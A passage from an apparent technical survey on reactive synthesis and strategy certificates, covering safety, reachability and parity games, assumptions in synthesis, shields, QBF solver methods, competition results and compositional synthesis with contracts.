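- From each of the agent's positions in the set, at least one move stays in the set.
- From each of the environment's positions in the set, every move stays in the set.

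If all four conditions hold, the agent wins by always choosing a move that keeps the run in the set. The run starts in the set and no move takes it out, so it never reaches a bad position, however long it lasts. The largest set that satisfies the last three conditions is the agent's *winning region*, but any set that satisfies all four is a valid certificate.

Take a game that starts at position 1:

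| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | 2, 4 |
| 2 | environment | 1, 3 |
| 3 | agent | 2, bad |
| 4 | environment | 1, bad |

The set {1, 2, 3} passes, and the agent's policy is to move to 2 whenever it has a choice. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} contains no bad position either, but the checker rejects it because the environment can move from 4 to the bad position. An agent that sometimes moves to 4 could pass any number of tests in which the environment happens to move back to 1.

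To find the winning region, a solver starts with the bad positions and repeatedly adds every position from which the environment can force the play into the set collected so far. The resulting set is the environment's *attractor*, which here consists of the bad position and position 4. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), this takes time proportional to the number of moves in the graph, and the positions outside the attractor always satisfy the conditions on moves.

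### Reaching a goal

When a specification requires the agent to reach a goal, staying in the winning region is not enough. Hofmann and Rueß illustrate this in *Certification for μ calculus with winning strategies* (2014) with a two-state system. From $s$, the agent can stay or move to the goal, $t$. Both states are winning, but an agent that stays at $s$ forever never reaches $t$.

The certificate therefore has to prove progress. A *ranking function* gives each position a number, with 0 for the goal. From each of the agent's other positions, some move must lead to a smaller number. From each of the environment's, every move must. For example:

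| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | nobody | none | 0 |
| P | agent | goal, S | 1 |
| Q | environment | goal, P | 2 |
| S | agent | S, Q, D | 3 |
| D | environment | S, C | ∞ |
| C | agent | D | ∞ |

From S, the agent moves to Q. The environment can then move to the goal or to P, and from P the agent moves to the goal. The rank of S is 3, so play reaches the goal in at most three moves. Whole numbers can't fall forever, so a policy that lowers the rank at every step must reach the goal.

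D and C have infinite rank because the agent can't force a win from them. If play reaches D, the environment moves to C, and the agent has to go back to D. *Games on Graphs* (2024) uses ranks in this way to prove that one of the two players always has a winning strategy. From a position of infinite rank, the environment can always move to another such position on its turn, and the agent has no other kind of move on its own turn. The environment can therefore keep play among these positions and away from the goal, so they are a safety certificate for the environment. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on games, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for such reachability games the most fundamental result in the book.

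### Parity conditions

No finite stretch of a run can violate the requirement "every request eventually receives a grant", because the grant may still come, and the agent is never finished because new requests keep arriving. *Parity conditions* can express this requirement and everything else that LTL can express. Each position has a whole number called its *priority*, and the agent wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Here, positions with an open request get priority 1 and all others get priority 2. The agent wins if it keeps clearing the requests, because priority 2 then occurs infinitely often, and loses if some request stays open forever, because only priority 1 does.

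In every parity game, the winner has a *memoryless* strategy, which chooses each move from the current position alone. (Any memory the policy needs is already part of the automaton's state.) Hofmann and Rueß use such a strategy as the certificate. The checker deletes all the agent's moves that the strategy doesn't choose, so that only the environment still has choices, and searches the remaining graph for a reachable cycle whose largest priority is odd. If such a cycle exists, the environment can repeat it forever and win. If there is none, the agent wins, because an environment that could win could do so with a memoryless strategy, and play would then end in such a cycle.

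A game with three positions shows the difference between a good choice and a bad one:

| Position | Who moves | Priority | Possible next positions | Progress measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | agent | 1 | B, C | (0, 1) |
| B | environment | 2 | A, B | (0, 0) |
| C | environment | 3 | A, B | (1, 0) |

If the agent always moves from A to B, the only cycles left are A–B and B on its own. The largest priority in both is 2, so the checker accepts the policy. If the agent always moves from A to C, the environment can return to A each time. The largest priority in the cycle A–C is 3, so the checker rejects the policy.

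This check is fast, but it has to search the whole graph. The table's last column holds a *progress measure*, which a checker can test one move at a time. *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (2017) describes a progress measure as a mapping that quantifies how close each state is to satisfying a property of infinite runs. For parity games it can be a list of counters, one for each odd priority, starting with the highest. The checker compares two lists by the first counter where they differ. At a position with priority $p$, it ignores the counters for priorities below $p$. If $p$ is even, the value must not rise on at least one move when the agent moves there, or on any move when the environment does. If $p$ is odd, the value must fall on at least one agent move or on every environment move.

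In the table, the first counter belongs to priority 3 and the second to priority 1. At A both counters matter, and the value falls from (0, 1) to (0, 0) on the move to B. At B only the first counter matters, and it stays at 0, so the second may rise again when the environment returns to A. At C the first counter must fall, and both moves lower it from 1 to 0.

To see why this proves a win, suppose the largest priority that recurs forever were an odd number $k$. From some point on, no higher priority would occur, so the counters for priorities $k$ and above, read as one number, would never rise and would fall at every visit to a position with priority $k$. That number can't fall infinitely often, so $k$ can't be odd. *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics via a Least-to-Greatest Transformation Based on Game Semantics* (2026) credits Jurdziński with proving in 2000 that the agent wins from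 every position where such a measure is defined.

### When no policy works

In each of these games, one player has a winning strategy, a property called *determinacy*. Dependency QBFs lack it, but here both players see the whole play so far, and determinacy follows from a more general theorem by Donald Martin. So whenever the agent can't win, the environment's winning strategy certifies this, as it does for ordinary QBFs. The local checks are the same as before, with the players' roles swapped. SemML can output the environment's strategy as a Mealy machine or circuit.

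These counterstrategies also help find mistakes in a specification. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues discuss an example in which the environment chooses an integer $x$ in each step and the agent answers with an integer $y$. The specification has two requirements:

- If $x < 2$, the agent's *next* $y$ must be greater than 1.
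- If $x \geq 2$, the agent's *current* $y$ must be less than $x$.

Each requirement looks harmless, but the environment wins by playing $x = 1$ and then $x = 2$. In the second step, $y$ would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no integer is. The full strategy that a synthesis tool extracts may be hard to read, so Rodríguez and colleagues look for short explanations like this one. They write the specification out for $k$ steps and ask a solver whether the environment has a list of moves that causes a violation whatever the agent does. With $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ for the requirements in the first two steps, the question for $k = 2$ is

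$$\exists x_0 x_1\, \forall y_0 y_1 : \lnot(\varphi_0 \land \varphi_1).$$

For $k = 1$ the answer is no, and for $k = 2$ the solver returns the moves above. When the environment can win only by reacting to the agent's moves, the formula needs more alternations between "there exists" and "for all", as in the contingent plans for finite games.

### Assumptions that a policy can break

If the environment wins, the designer usually adds assumptions about it. The new specification is $A \rightarrow G$, where $A$ stands for the assumptions and $G$ for the guarantees, so the agent has to deliver $G$ only in runs where $A$ holds. The implication is also true when $A$ is false, so the agent can satisfy it by making the environment break its assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets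 injured, and then injures one.

Their formal example again has requests and grants. The designer assumes that requests keep coming forever and that no new request follows an unanswered one before a grant. The agent must guarantee a grant one step after each request. An agent that never grants anything satisfies this specification because it forces the environment to break one of the assumptions. After the first request, the environment must either stop making requests or make another before a grant. A sound checker would accept this policy, because the mistake is in the specification.

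Real tools produce such policies. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a maze of six cells that two robots share. The robot under design must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the designer assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two corners. Both have to pass through the two middle cells. A sensible policy waits for the other robot to clear the way and then crosses. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a policy that waits for the other robot to leave the lower part of the maze, moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't start moving at once, the designed robot stays in the middle passage. Either way, the other robot can't keep visiting its corners, so the designed robot no longer has to visit its own.

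One remedy is to change what the implication means. GR(1), a restricted form of LTL for which synthesis is much faster, requires the agent to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The agent that never grants then loses, because it misses a grant before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that the loophole returns if the guarantee is only that a grant must come eventually, because there is then no moment at which the agent breaks it first.

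Another option is to test the assumptions before synthesis. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that some environment be able to satisfy them whatever the agent does. A tool can check this by swapping the roles of the two players. The assumptions in the request example rightly fail this test. Those in the maze also fail, even though a good policy exists, because a robot that blocks the passage can always prevent them from being satisfied. Bloem and colleagues call such a condition "rather strong". A less drastic check, from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), shows designers the positions from which the agent can force a violation of the assumptions, so that they can judge whether this matters.

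Majumdar and colleagues put the condition on the policy instead. They call a policy *non-conflicting* if, after every finite part of a run, the environment can still fulfil its assumptions about what happens infinitely often. In the maze, their algorithm finds the policy that waits and then crosses. Its running time grows quadratically with the size of the game, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. To establish that a policy is non-conflicting, a checker has to examine the graph of everything that can happen under it. Examining runs one at a time isn't enough, because the property depends on which other continuations were available.

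If the environment is a second component that someone else will build, *assume-guarantee synthesis* may fit better. Each component must meet its own specification alongside every version of the other component that meets its own. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, one component must raise a signal infinitely often but never in two consecutive steps, and the other must repeat the signal one step later. A second component that reads the signal and copies it works with every version of the first, while one that follows a fixed three-step cycle works with only some.

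An environment can also break its assumptions without the agent causing it. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that guarantees service only when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the specification permits the system to serve none of them. *Robust* synthesis therefore requires guarantees to degrade gradually. For example, a *$k$-resilient* policy keeps its guarantees through episodes of up to $k$ violations of the safety assumptions, provided that long enough periods without violations separate the episodes. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) starts from a record of the unexpected behaviour and weakens the assumptions until they allow it. The weaker assumptions may no longer support the original guarantees. A useful method has to preserve as much of those guarantees as it can, because dropping all the assumptions and guarantees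 would solve the problem trivially.

### Plans that try again

In planning research, a *strong plan* reaches the goal whatever outcomes the agent's actions have. It is a winning strategy in a reachability game, and a ranking function certifies it. Often no strong plan exists. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup that may slip and land back on the table. No number of attempts guarantees success, because the cup could slip every time.

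"Keep trying until it works" is still a reasonable policy. It is a *strong cyclic plan*: from every state the plan can lead to, some sequence of outcomes under the plan reaches the goal. Whether the agent gets there depends on the fairness assumption that if it takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often.

The certificate is again a region with ranks. Every outcome of the chosen actions must stay in the region, but only one outcome of each action has to lower the rank. The cup has rank 1 on the table and 0 in the gripper. A successful attempt lowers the rank and a failed one leaves it at 1, which a strong plan would not allow. If a plan chooses its action from the current state alone, this certificate guarantees that every fair run reaches the goal. Suppose a fair run never did. Some of the finitely many states would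 then recur forever, and the agent would take the chosen action infinitely often in the lowest-ranked of them. By fairness, the outcome that lowers the rank would also occur infinitely often, so a state of even lower rank would recur forever, which is a contradiction.

Fairness is a substantial assumption. It holds with probability 1 if each outcome has a fixed positive probability and attempts are independent, but it fails against an opponent who knocks the cup away every time. Even under fairness, the certificate does not limit the number of attempts.

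### Shields

A winning region can also protect an unverified policy. A *shield* is a program that checks each action before it takes effect. Rodríguez and colleagues use a kind that intervenes only when the agent's action would violate a safety constraint. A shield built from a winning region allows every action that stays in the region and replaces any other action with one that does. In the safety game above, the shield blocks the move from 1 to 4. Position 4 is not itself bad, so a filter that checked only for bad positions would allow the move. But the environment moves next from 4, and the shield can't prevent it from moving to the bad position.

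The agent may be a neural network of any size, and its developers may retrain it at any time. The safety guarantee depends on the region, the shield's code and how accurately the game models the surroundings. If the environment wins the safety game from the start, no shield can guarantee safety. Rodríguez and colleagues developed their short explanations for this case.

Shields of this kind don't make an agent do anything useful. In the reachability game above, a shield that only keeps the agent among the winning positions would let it stay at S forever. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* that most methods that leave the agent a choice of actions cover only safety. *Strategy templates* cover more than safety. They forbid some moves, allow others only finitely often, and name groups of moves from which the agent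 must choose infinitely often if it keeps returning to positions where those moves are available. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a robot has to service factory machines forever but may enter a radiation area only finitely often. The template leaves open when and how many times the robot enters the area. But no finite part of a run can show that the robot has broken such a rule, so a filter has to enforce something stricter, such as a fixed quota of visits.

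### Logics that quantify over strategies

LTL describes single runs. The statement that an agent has a policy for which every run is safe lies outside the formula, in the definition of synthesis. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, brings it inside. The formula

$$\langle\langle \text{robot} \rangle\rangle\, \mathbf{G}\, \text{safe}$$

states that the robot has a strategy that keeps "safe" true forever, whatever everyone else does. The brackets can also contain several agents, who then act as a team. The certificates for simple ATL formulas are the ones described above: a closed region for "always" and a ranking function for "eventually".

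ATL has no names for strategies, so it is hard to make two different statements about the same policy. *Strategy logic*, by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, has variables that stand for strategies. With $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $e$ and $e'$ for strategies of the environment, one can write

$$\exists \pi\; \bigl[\, (\forall e : A \rightarrow G) \;\land\; (\exists e' : A) \,\bigr].$$

The first part is the usual synthesis problem with assumptions. The second part requires that the environment can satisfy its assumptions against the same policy. This rules out the robot that slugs produced for the maze, because whatever the other robot does, it can't keep visiting its corners. The second part is weaker than the non-conflicting condition, which requires that the environment still have a strategy for satisfying its assumptions after every finite part of a run.

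## Finding a strategy, and how the cost grows

A checker needs a finished strategy, and finding one is usually the step that takes the most computation. Trying every candidate is infeasible. An agent that observes ten true/false values and answers with one has $2^{1024}$ possible policies, because each of the 1,024 observations can receive either answer. Solvers therefore try to discard many candidates at once. The method they use also determines what evidence they can produce for outsiders.

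### Searching by counterexample

Take a small table with four plans and four possible responses. A tick means that the plan meets its specification against that response.

| Plan | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| C | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* keeps a list of responses, empty at first, and proposes only plans that succeed against everything on the list. Here it takes three rounds:

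1. Every plan qualifies, and the solver proposes A. A search for a response that defeats A finds R2, which goes on the list.
2. Only B and D succeed against R2. The solver proposes B, R1 defeats it, and R1 goes on the list.
3. Only D succeeds against both R1 and R2. No response defeats D, so the search is over.

The solver never had to propose C, because R2 had ruled it out together with A.

In practice the table is far too large to write down, so two formulas replace it. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean that plan $x$ succeeds against response $y$, and let $y_1,\ldots,y_k$ be the responses on the list. In each round a propositional solver first looks for a plan $x$ that satisfies

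$$\varphi(x,y_1)\land\cdots\land\varphi(x,y_k),$$

and then, for that plan, for a response $y$ that satisfies $\lnot\varphi(x,y)$. Every unsuccessful round eliminates at least one plan and adds a response that was not on the list before. The search therefore ends, though possibly only after as many rounds as there are plans. It is fast when a few responses expose most of the bad plans.

In the last round no defeating response exists, and the propositional solver's proof of this certifies the plan. Now suppose that R4 also defeated D. The list would grow to R1, R2 and R4, and no plan would be left, since A and C fail against R2, B against R1 and D against R4. These three responses, together with a proof that no plan succeeds against all of them, certify that no fixed plan works. (A policy that sees the response before it acts might still work.)

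The same loop can search for policies by building functions instead of plans. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026), a report on the latest competition for QBF solvers, describes how Pedant does this for dependency QBFs. Pedant builds candidate Skolem functions, looks for environment moves for which their output is wrong, and repairs the functions until no such move exists or the formula turns out to be false. If no such move exists, the finished functions are the certificate.

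### Other search methods

*Quantifier expansion* removes "for all" in the way that preprocessors do, with a separate copy of the agent's later moves for each case. For $\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\;\varphi(x,y,z)$ this gives

$$\varphi(x,y_1,z_1)\land\varphi(x,y_2,z_2)\land\cdots$$

The solver RAReQS adds a case only when a counterexample requires it. If the cases so far have no common solution, the formula is false, and an ordinary propositional refutation of them certifies this. To show that the formula is true, the solver fixes $x$ and collects replies $z$ until every $y$ has at least one reply that works. The policy then tries the replies in order and plays the first that works. QFUN shortens the list of replies by using machine learning to guess whole functions from the cases seen so far.

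A *clause learning* solver sets the variables one at a time, usually in prefix order, until the position is clearly won or lost. It then identifies the choices responsible and records them, as a new clause after a loss or an "and" term after a win, so that the search can skip later positions with the same cause. Each recorded clause follows by Q-resolution steps. A solver that logs these steps has a Q-resolution proof when it finishes, from which Balabanov and Jiang's method extracts a policy. DepQBF and Qute are solvers of this type.

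*Clausal abstraction*, the method of the solver CAQE, compares moves by the clauses they leave unsatisfied. Beyersdorff (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Complexity of CAQE*, illustrates it with a game in which the first player sets $x_1$ and $x_2$, the opponent sets $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the first player sets $y_1$ and $y_2$. The first player has to satisfy six clauses:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1)\; x_1\lor u_1\lor y_1 &\quad &(2)\; x_1\lor x_2\lor u_2\lor y_2 &\quad &(3)\; \lnot y_1\lor\lnot y_2\\
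&(4)\; \lnot x_1\lor\lnot u_1\lor y_1 & &(5)\; \lnot x_1\lor\lnot u_2\lor y_2 & &(6)\; \lnot x_2\lor\lnot u_2\lor y_2
\end{aligned}$$

| First move $(x_1,x_2)$ | Clauses still open |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 3, 6 |
| (1, 0) | 3, 4, 5 |
| (1, 1) | 3, 4, 5, 6 |

The move (1, 1) leaves open every clause that (1, 0) does, plus clause 6. If the opponent can win after (1, 0), the same reply wins after (1, 1), so three tests are enough. CAQE uses a propositional solver to pick each new move. For each earlier move that failed, the new move must satisfy at least one clause that the failed move left open. In this game all the tests fail and the opponent wins. The record of the run contains the opponent's strategy as a list of cases. For any first move, the opponent finds a tested move whose open clauses are all open now, and plays the reply that defeated it.

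For endless safety games, solvers compute the environment's attractor by adding positions until the set stops changing, which makes it a *fixpoint*. Forty true/false state variables give about a trillion positions, so tools store sets of positions as *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs), graphs that test one variable after another and merge identical parts. For example, a diagram with 79 decision nodes describes the half of all positions in which an even number of the 40 variables are true. Other sets have no small diagram, and Křetínský and colleagues call the dependence of diagram size on variable order notorious. The final diagram describes the winning region, which is the certificate, and checking its moves becomes a set of propositional problems.

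In a competition for parity games, the tool Knor took 12.7 seconds for 122 games when it listed the positions and 1.6 seconds when it used diagrams. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) adds that most of these games were easy and that tools spent much of their time reading the input. The comparison therefore shows more about storing games than about solving hard ones.

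*Bounded synthesis* replaces "eventually" with a deadline. For the bus arbiter, "every request is eventually granted" becomes "every request is granted within $b$ steps", which is a safety requirement. If the agent loses this stricter game, the tool raises $b$ and tries again. Other tools limit the policy's memory instead and use a propositional or QBF solver to look for a machine with at most $b$ states. Failure at one bound doesn't rule out success at a larger one, so tools such as sdf search for a winning strategy for the environment at the same time. The certificate is the machine and a set of counters that track how much of each deadline has passed. A checker has to confirm that no move pushes a counter past $b$.

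SemML uses *learned guidance*. It labels each state of its automaton with the formulas the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and a machine-learning model uses these labels to estimate which moves lead to a win. A second model predicts which player's strategy the tool should look for first. The developers trained both models only on synthetic data. The output is the same kind of machine or circuit that an unguided search produces.

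### Limits on the size of certificates

If every true QBF had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, deciding whether a QBF is true would be in NP. Since this problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, NP and PSPACE would then be the same class. Nobody has ruled this out, but few researchers believe it. The argument holds for every certificate format, however clever the search, but it assumes that the checker reads a fixed text. It does not apply to a checker that can question the prover.

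One might hope for less, namely that strategies are always short circuits even if checking them is hard. Take the formulas with only two blocks, $\forall x\,\exists y\;\varphi(x,y)$. If every true one had a Skolem function $f$ with a circuit of polynomial size, each would be equivalent to

$$\exists f\;\forall x\;\varphi(x,f(x)),$$

where $f$ ranges over short circuits. Any "for all, there exists" claim could then become a "there exists, for all" claim of similar length. The *polynomial hierarchy* classifies problems by how many times such quantifiers alternate. With this swap, $\exists\forall\exists$ would turn into $\exists\exists\forall$, which is just $\exists\forall$, and longer prefixes would shrink in the same way. The whole hierarchy would collapse to two quantifiers. If short circuits existed for all true QBFs, PSPACE would collapse with it. Most researchers expect neither, so there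 are probably finite games that the agent can win only with strategies too large to write down.

For specifications in LTL, the size of the policy has a lower bound that depends on no unproved assumption. Suppose the environment sends a word of $n$ bits, $r_1,\ldots,r_n$, in every step. At one step it also sets a marker $q$, and the agent must then set $a$ to true exactly if the current word has occurred before. Assuming that the marker appears exactly once, the specification is

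$$\mathbf{F}(q\land a)\;\leftrightarrow\;\mathbf{F}\Bigl(\lnot q\land\mathbf{F}\,q\land\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i\leftrightarrow\mathbf{F}(q\land r_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". The right-hand side describes a step before the marker whose word agrees in every bit with the word at the marker.

The formula's length grows only in proportion to $n$, but the agent has to remember the set of words seen so far. If two sets differ, some word belongs to only one of them, and the agent has to answer differently when that word comes with the marker. It therefore needs a separate memory state for every set. There are $2^n$ words and $2^{2^n}$ sets, so $n=5$ gives 32 words and about 4.3 billion sets. A circuit is much smaller than the list of states because it can use one memory bit per word, but that is still $2^n$ bits, or about a trillion for $n=40$.

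There are also games with small strategies that a particular search method cannot find quickly. Beyersdorff analyses a basic version of CAQE, without its later optimisations, and counts each call to a propositional solver as one step. Every finished run yields a winning strategy, for whichever player wins, that is no larger than the run. A strategy's size here is the number of different replies it contains, so if every winning strategy needs many different replies, every run must be long.

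The *equality formulas* show how bad this can get. The first player sets $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, the opponent sets $u_1,\ldots,u_n$, and the first player sets $t_1,\ldots,t_n$. For each $i$, two clauses force $t_i$ to be true if $u_i=x_i$:

$$(x_i\lor u_i\lor t_i)\land(\lnot x_i\lor\lnot u_i\lor t_i).$$

A final clause requires at least one $t_i$ to be false. The opponent wins if and only if it copies every $x_i$. This strategy can be written as a circuit of $n$ wires, but it has $2^n$ different replies, so the basic procedure needs at least $2^n$ steps, over a billion for $n=30$.

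The real solver behaves similarly. On a family of formulas that combine a single long clause with equality constraints, Peyrer and Pulina report that CAQE got no further than $n=15$ in 900 seconds, while Qute solved every formula up to the maximum of $n=70$. CAQE also reached 70 when the preprocessor Bloqqer simplified the formulas first.

Beyersdorff proves that, for formulas with three quantifier blocks and after some preprocessing, clause learning proofs are never much longer than those of the basic CAQE procedure and are sometimes exponentially shorter. The comparison leaves out purely propositional steps. Versions of CAQE have nevertheless won the main track of every QBF evaluation since 2017, so worst-case proof size is evidently a poor guide to which solver is fastest in practice. Beyersdorff attributes these wins to CAQE's heavy use of propositional solvers and to its optimisations.

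### What the tools can solve

SYNTCOMP is a yearly competition for tools that synthesise policies from formal specifications. Křetínský and colleagues compared SemML 2.0 with three other tools on the 1,585 LTL tasks in its 2025 collection. All four tools solved 924 of the tasks in under 10 seconds, and no tool solved another 128 within 30 minutes. At least one tool solved each of the remaining 533 within 30 minutes, but not all four did so in under 10 seconds.

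| Tool | Winner decided | Mealy machine as output | Circuit as output | Circuit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

A circuit earns 2 quality points if it is as small as the smallest that any of the four tools found, and 1 point if it is about ten times as large. On tasks where at least one tool took more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 was on average 2.6 times as fast as Strix, which last competed in 2023 or earlier. The developers made these measurements themselves, but they used the competition's tasks and scoring.

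Every tool in the table decided whether a policy exists for more tasks than it produced a circuit for. For SemML 2.0 the gap was 37 tasks, partly because it spends time making circuits small. In a faster mode that skips some of this work, it finished 1,392 tasks, but its quality score dropped to 1.59. The synthesis columns are the relevant ones for a designer who needs a certificate, because an answer that a policy exists contains nothing to check without the circuit.

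A high success rate in the competition is also weak evidence about large systems, because the typical specification is small. Jacobs and colleagues report that the median formula in the 2021 collection had 896 characters, 4 inputs and 3 outputs, although the largest had 70 inputs. They also note that industry had not adopted reactive synthesis. The competition checks synthesised policies with a model checker, but assumes that a policy is correct if it is too large to check. This happened only a handful of times, but a safety certificate should not rely on that assumption.

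The QBF Gallery 2026 gave each solver 900 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory per formula. Three of its families resemble the problems discussed so far. The Connect Four formulas start from an empty or partly filled board. The general-game formulas express that a player can reach the full score within a given number of steps, whatever the other players do. The bounded-synthesis formulas express that a machine with at most $k$ states satisfies or defeats an LTL specification. Peyrer and Pulina first tried all submitted formulas with a limit of 300 seconds and then selected some for the competition. The table below gives average sizes for the selected formulas, without preprocessing. Its last column covers all submitted formulas.

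| Family | Clauses | Variables | "For all" variables | Quantifier alternations | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | about 9,000 | about 2,000 | 20–26 | 6–24 | 27 of 170 (16%) |
| General games | 46,000–56,000 | 13,000–19,000 | 95–99 | 24–72 | 37 of 152 (24%) |
| Bounded synthesis | 219,000 | 62,000 | 5 | 2 | 35 of 115 (30%) |

The bounded-synthesis formulas have only five "for all" variables on average, yet they had the largest share left unsolved. Across all families in this track, Peyrer and Pulina found no strong link between such statistics and difficulty. We therefore can't reliably predict whether a solver will finish from a formula's size alone.

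In the competition itself, the winners solved between 50 and 59 per cent of the formulas:

| Track | Formulas | Winner | Solved by the winner | Solved by any eligible solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 306 | CAQE with Bloqqer | 154 | 188 |
| Circuits | 376 | cqesto with CaDiCaL | 222 | 297 |
| Dependency QBFs | 320 | P3 | 169 | 187 |

P3, a simplified version of Pedant, won the track for dependency QBFs using counterexample-guided search for Skolem functions. In the circuit track, the solvers together solved 75 more formulas than the winner alone, so running several in parallel is an easy way to solve more. Preprocessing mattered more than raising the memory limit to 128 gigabytes, which changed little. When Bloqqer preprocessed the formulas for every solver in the clause track, one version of DepQBF solved 166 instead of 140 and overtook CAQE, which solved 163.

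Some solvers gave wrong answers. On one Connect Four formula, 13 solver configurations reported "true" and six reported "false". Peyrer and Pulina used DepQBF to produce a certificate, which confirmed that the formula is true, and they disqualified the six. Five of these were versions of HybridQBF, whose developers later found that the errors occurred only with one build of a preprocessor they had included. In the dependency track, two solvers disagreed with the rest on five formulas. The functions Pedant produced for these formulas passed the check, and the two solvers were disqualified. Comparing answers could not have exposed every such error, because 22 of the 297 formulas solved in the circuit track were each solved by only one configuration.

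### Solved board games

QBF solvers still handle only short or small board games, while programs designed for a single game can go further. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) reports that solvers settled all 30 selected formulas about a generalised tic-tac-toe, but failed to settle 4 of 20 about Hex, and 6 of 20 about Connect Four and a game called Breakthrough. Specialised programs had solved the full game of Connect Four by 1988, showing that the first player can force a win.

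Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in 2007 that checkers, which has about $5\times10^{20}$ positions, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their programs worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the outcome of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until every line they needed reached one of these positions. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported that Othello on the standard board, with roughly $10^{28}$ positions, is also a draw. He used a modified version of an existing Othello program to evaluate positions with 36 empty squares and derived the value of the starting position from the results.

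Proving that a game is a draw requires two certificates, a strategy for each player that never loses. Each is much smaller than the full game tree because it fixes one player's moves. With ten legal moves per turn, a game of 20 turns has $10^{20}$ possible courses, but only $10^{10}$ remain once one player follows a strategy. Even so, the whole proof for checkers would have taken tens of terabytes, so Schaeffer's group kept only about ten million positions from the top of it. When someone follows a line beyond the stored part, the program searches again to fill in the rest.

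An outsider can therefore check the top of the proof, where each stored value must follow from the values below it. The values at the bottom come from large searches and from the endgame databases, so an outsider must either trust those programs or repeat their work. The databases could in principle come with a certificate that a simple program checks one position at a time. That program would need a ranking function for the won positions, such as the number of moves to the win, but the checkers databases store only "win", "loss" or "draw".

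Spot checks provide limited assurance. If an outsider repeated the search for 1,000 randomly chosen Othello positions and found no error, about 0.3 per cent of the values could still be wrong, or three million in a billion. Most of these errors would probably not affect the final result, because a player usually has other moves that also hold the draw, but a single error at a critical position could change it.

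### Splitting the problem into components

Building several small strategies takes less computation than building one large one. When a specification consists of requirements that share inputs but no outputs, each requirement can have its own policy, and the policies run side by side. Two policies with 1,000 states each need 2,000 states when described separately, whereas a single machine that does both jobs may need a million. Jacobs and colleagues report that ltlsynt has split specifications this way since 2021, whenever they permit it.

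Components that affect each other need an agreement. In 2021 Bernd Finkbeiner and Noemi Passing proposed *certifying synthesis*, in which the solver looks for a policy for each component together with a *contract*, a guarantee about that component's behaviour on which the others may rely. (They call the contracts certificates.) For two components with policies $\pi_1,\pi_2$, specifications $\varphi_1,\varphi_2$ and contracts $g_1,g_2$, the conditions are

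$$\pi_1\models g_1\land(g_2\rightarrow\varphi_1),\qquad \pi_2\models g_2\land(g_1\rightarrow\varphi_2),$$

where $\models$ means that every run of the policy satisfies the formula, whatever everything else does. A checker can examine each condition on its own. Together they imply that both specifications hold, because $\pi_1$ delivers $g_1$, which gives $\varphi_2$, and $\pi_2$ delivers $g_2$, which gives $\varphi_1$.

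Two robots share a crossing that each must use repeatedly, and they must never be in it together. The first robot's contract is to occupy the crossing only in even-numbered steps, and the second's is to occupy it only in odd-numbered steps. Each robot can then plan without knowing anything else about the other. If each has a million states, a joint search may have to cover a trillion combinations, while two separate searches cover about two million each, because each must also track whether the step is even or odd.

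Each contract has to hold unconditionally. Suppose each robot instead promised to send a message eventually if the other did. Both could keep this promise by staying silent forever. Unconditional contracts also prevent the problem in the maze, where a robot escaped its task by making the other break an assumption, because neither robot in the crossing can make the other break its contract.

Contracts also reduce the work of rechecking after a change. If a supplier replaces the first robot's policy, a checker only has to test the new policy against $g_1$ and $g_2\rightarrow\varphi_1$, and the second robot's certificate remains valid. The approach depends on finding contracts that are simpler than the policies. In Finkbeiner and Passing's experiments, it was much faster than standard methods for synthesising several components, as long as reasonably small contracts existed. If each robot's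 correct move depends on nearly everything the other has done, each contract has to describe nearly all of its robot's policy, and splitting the problem saves little work.

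## Checking a claim by questioning the prover

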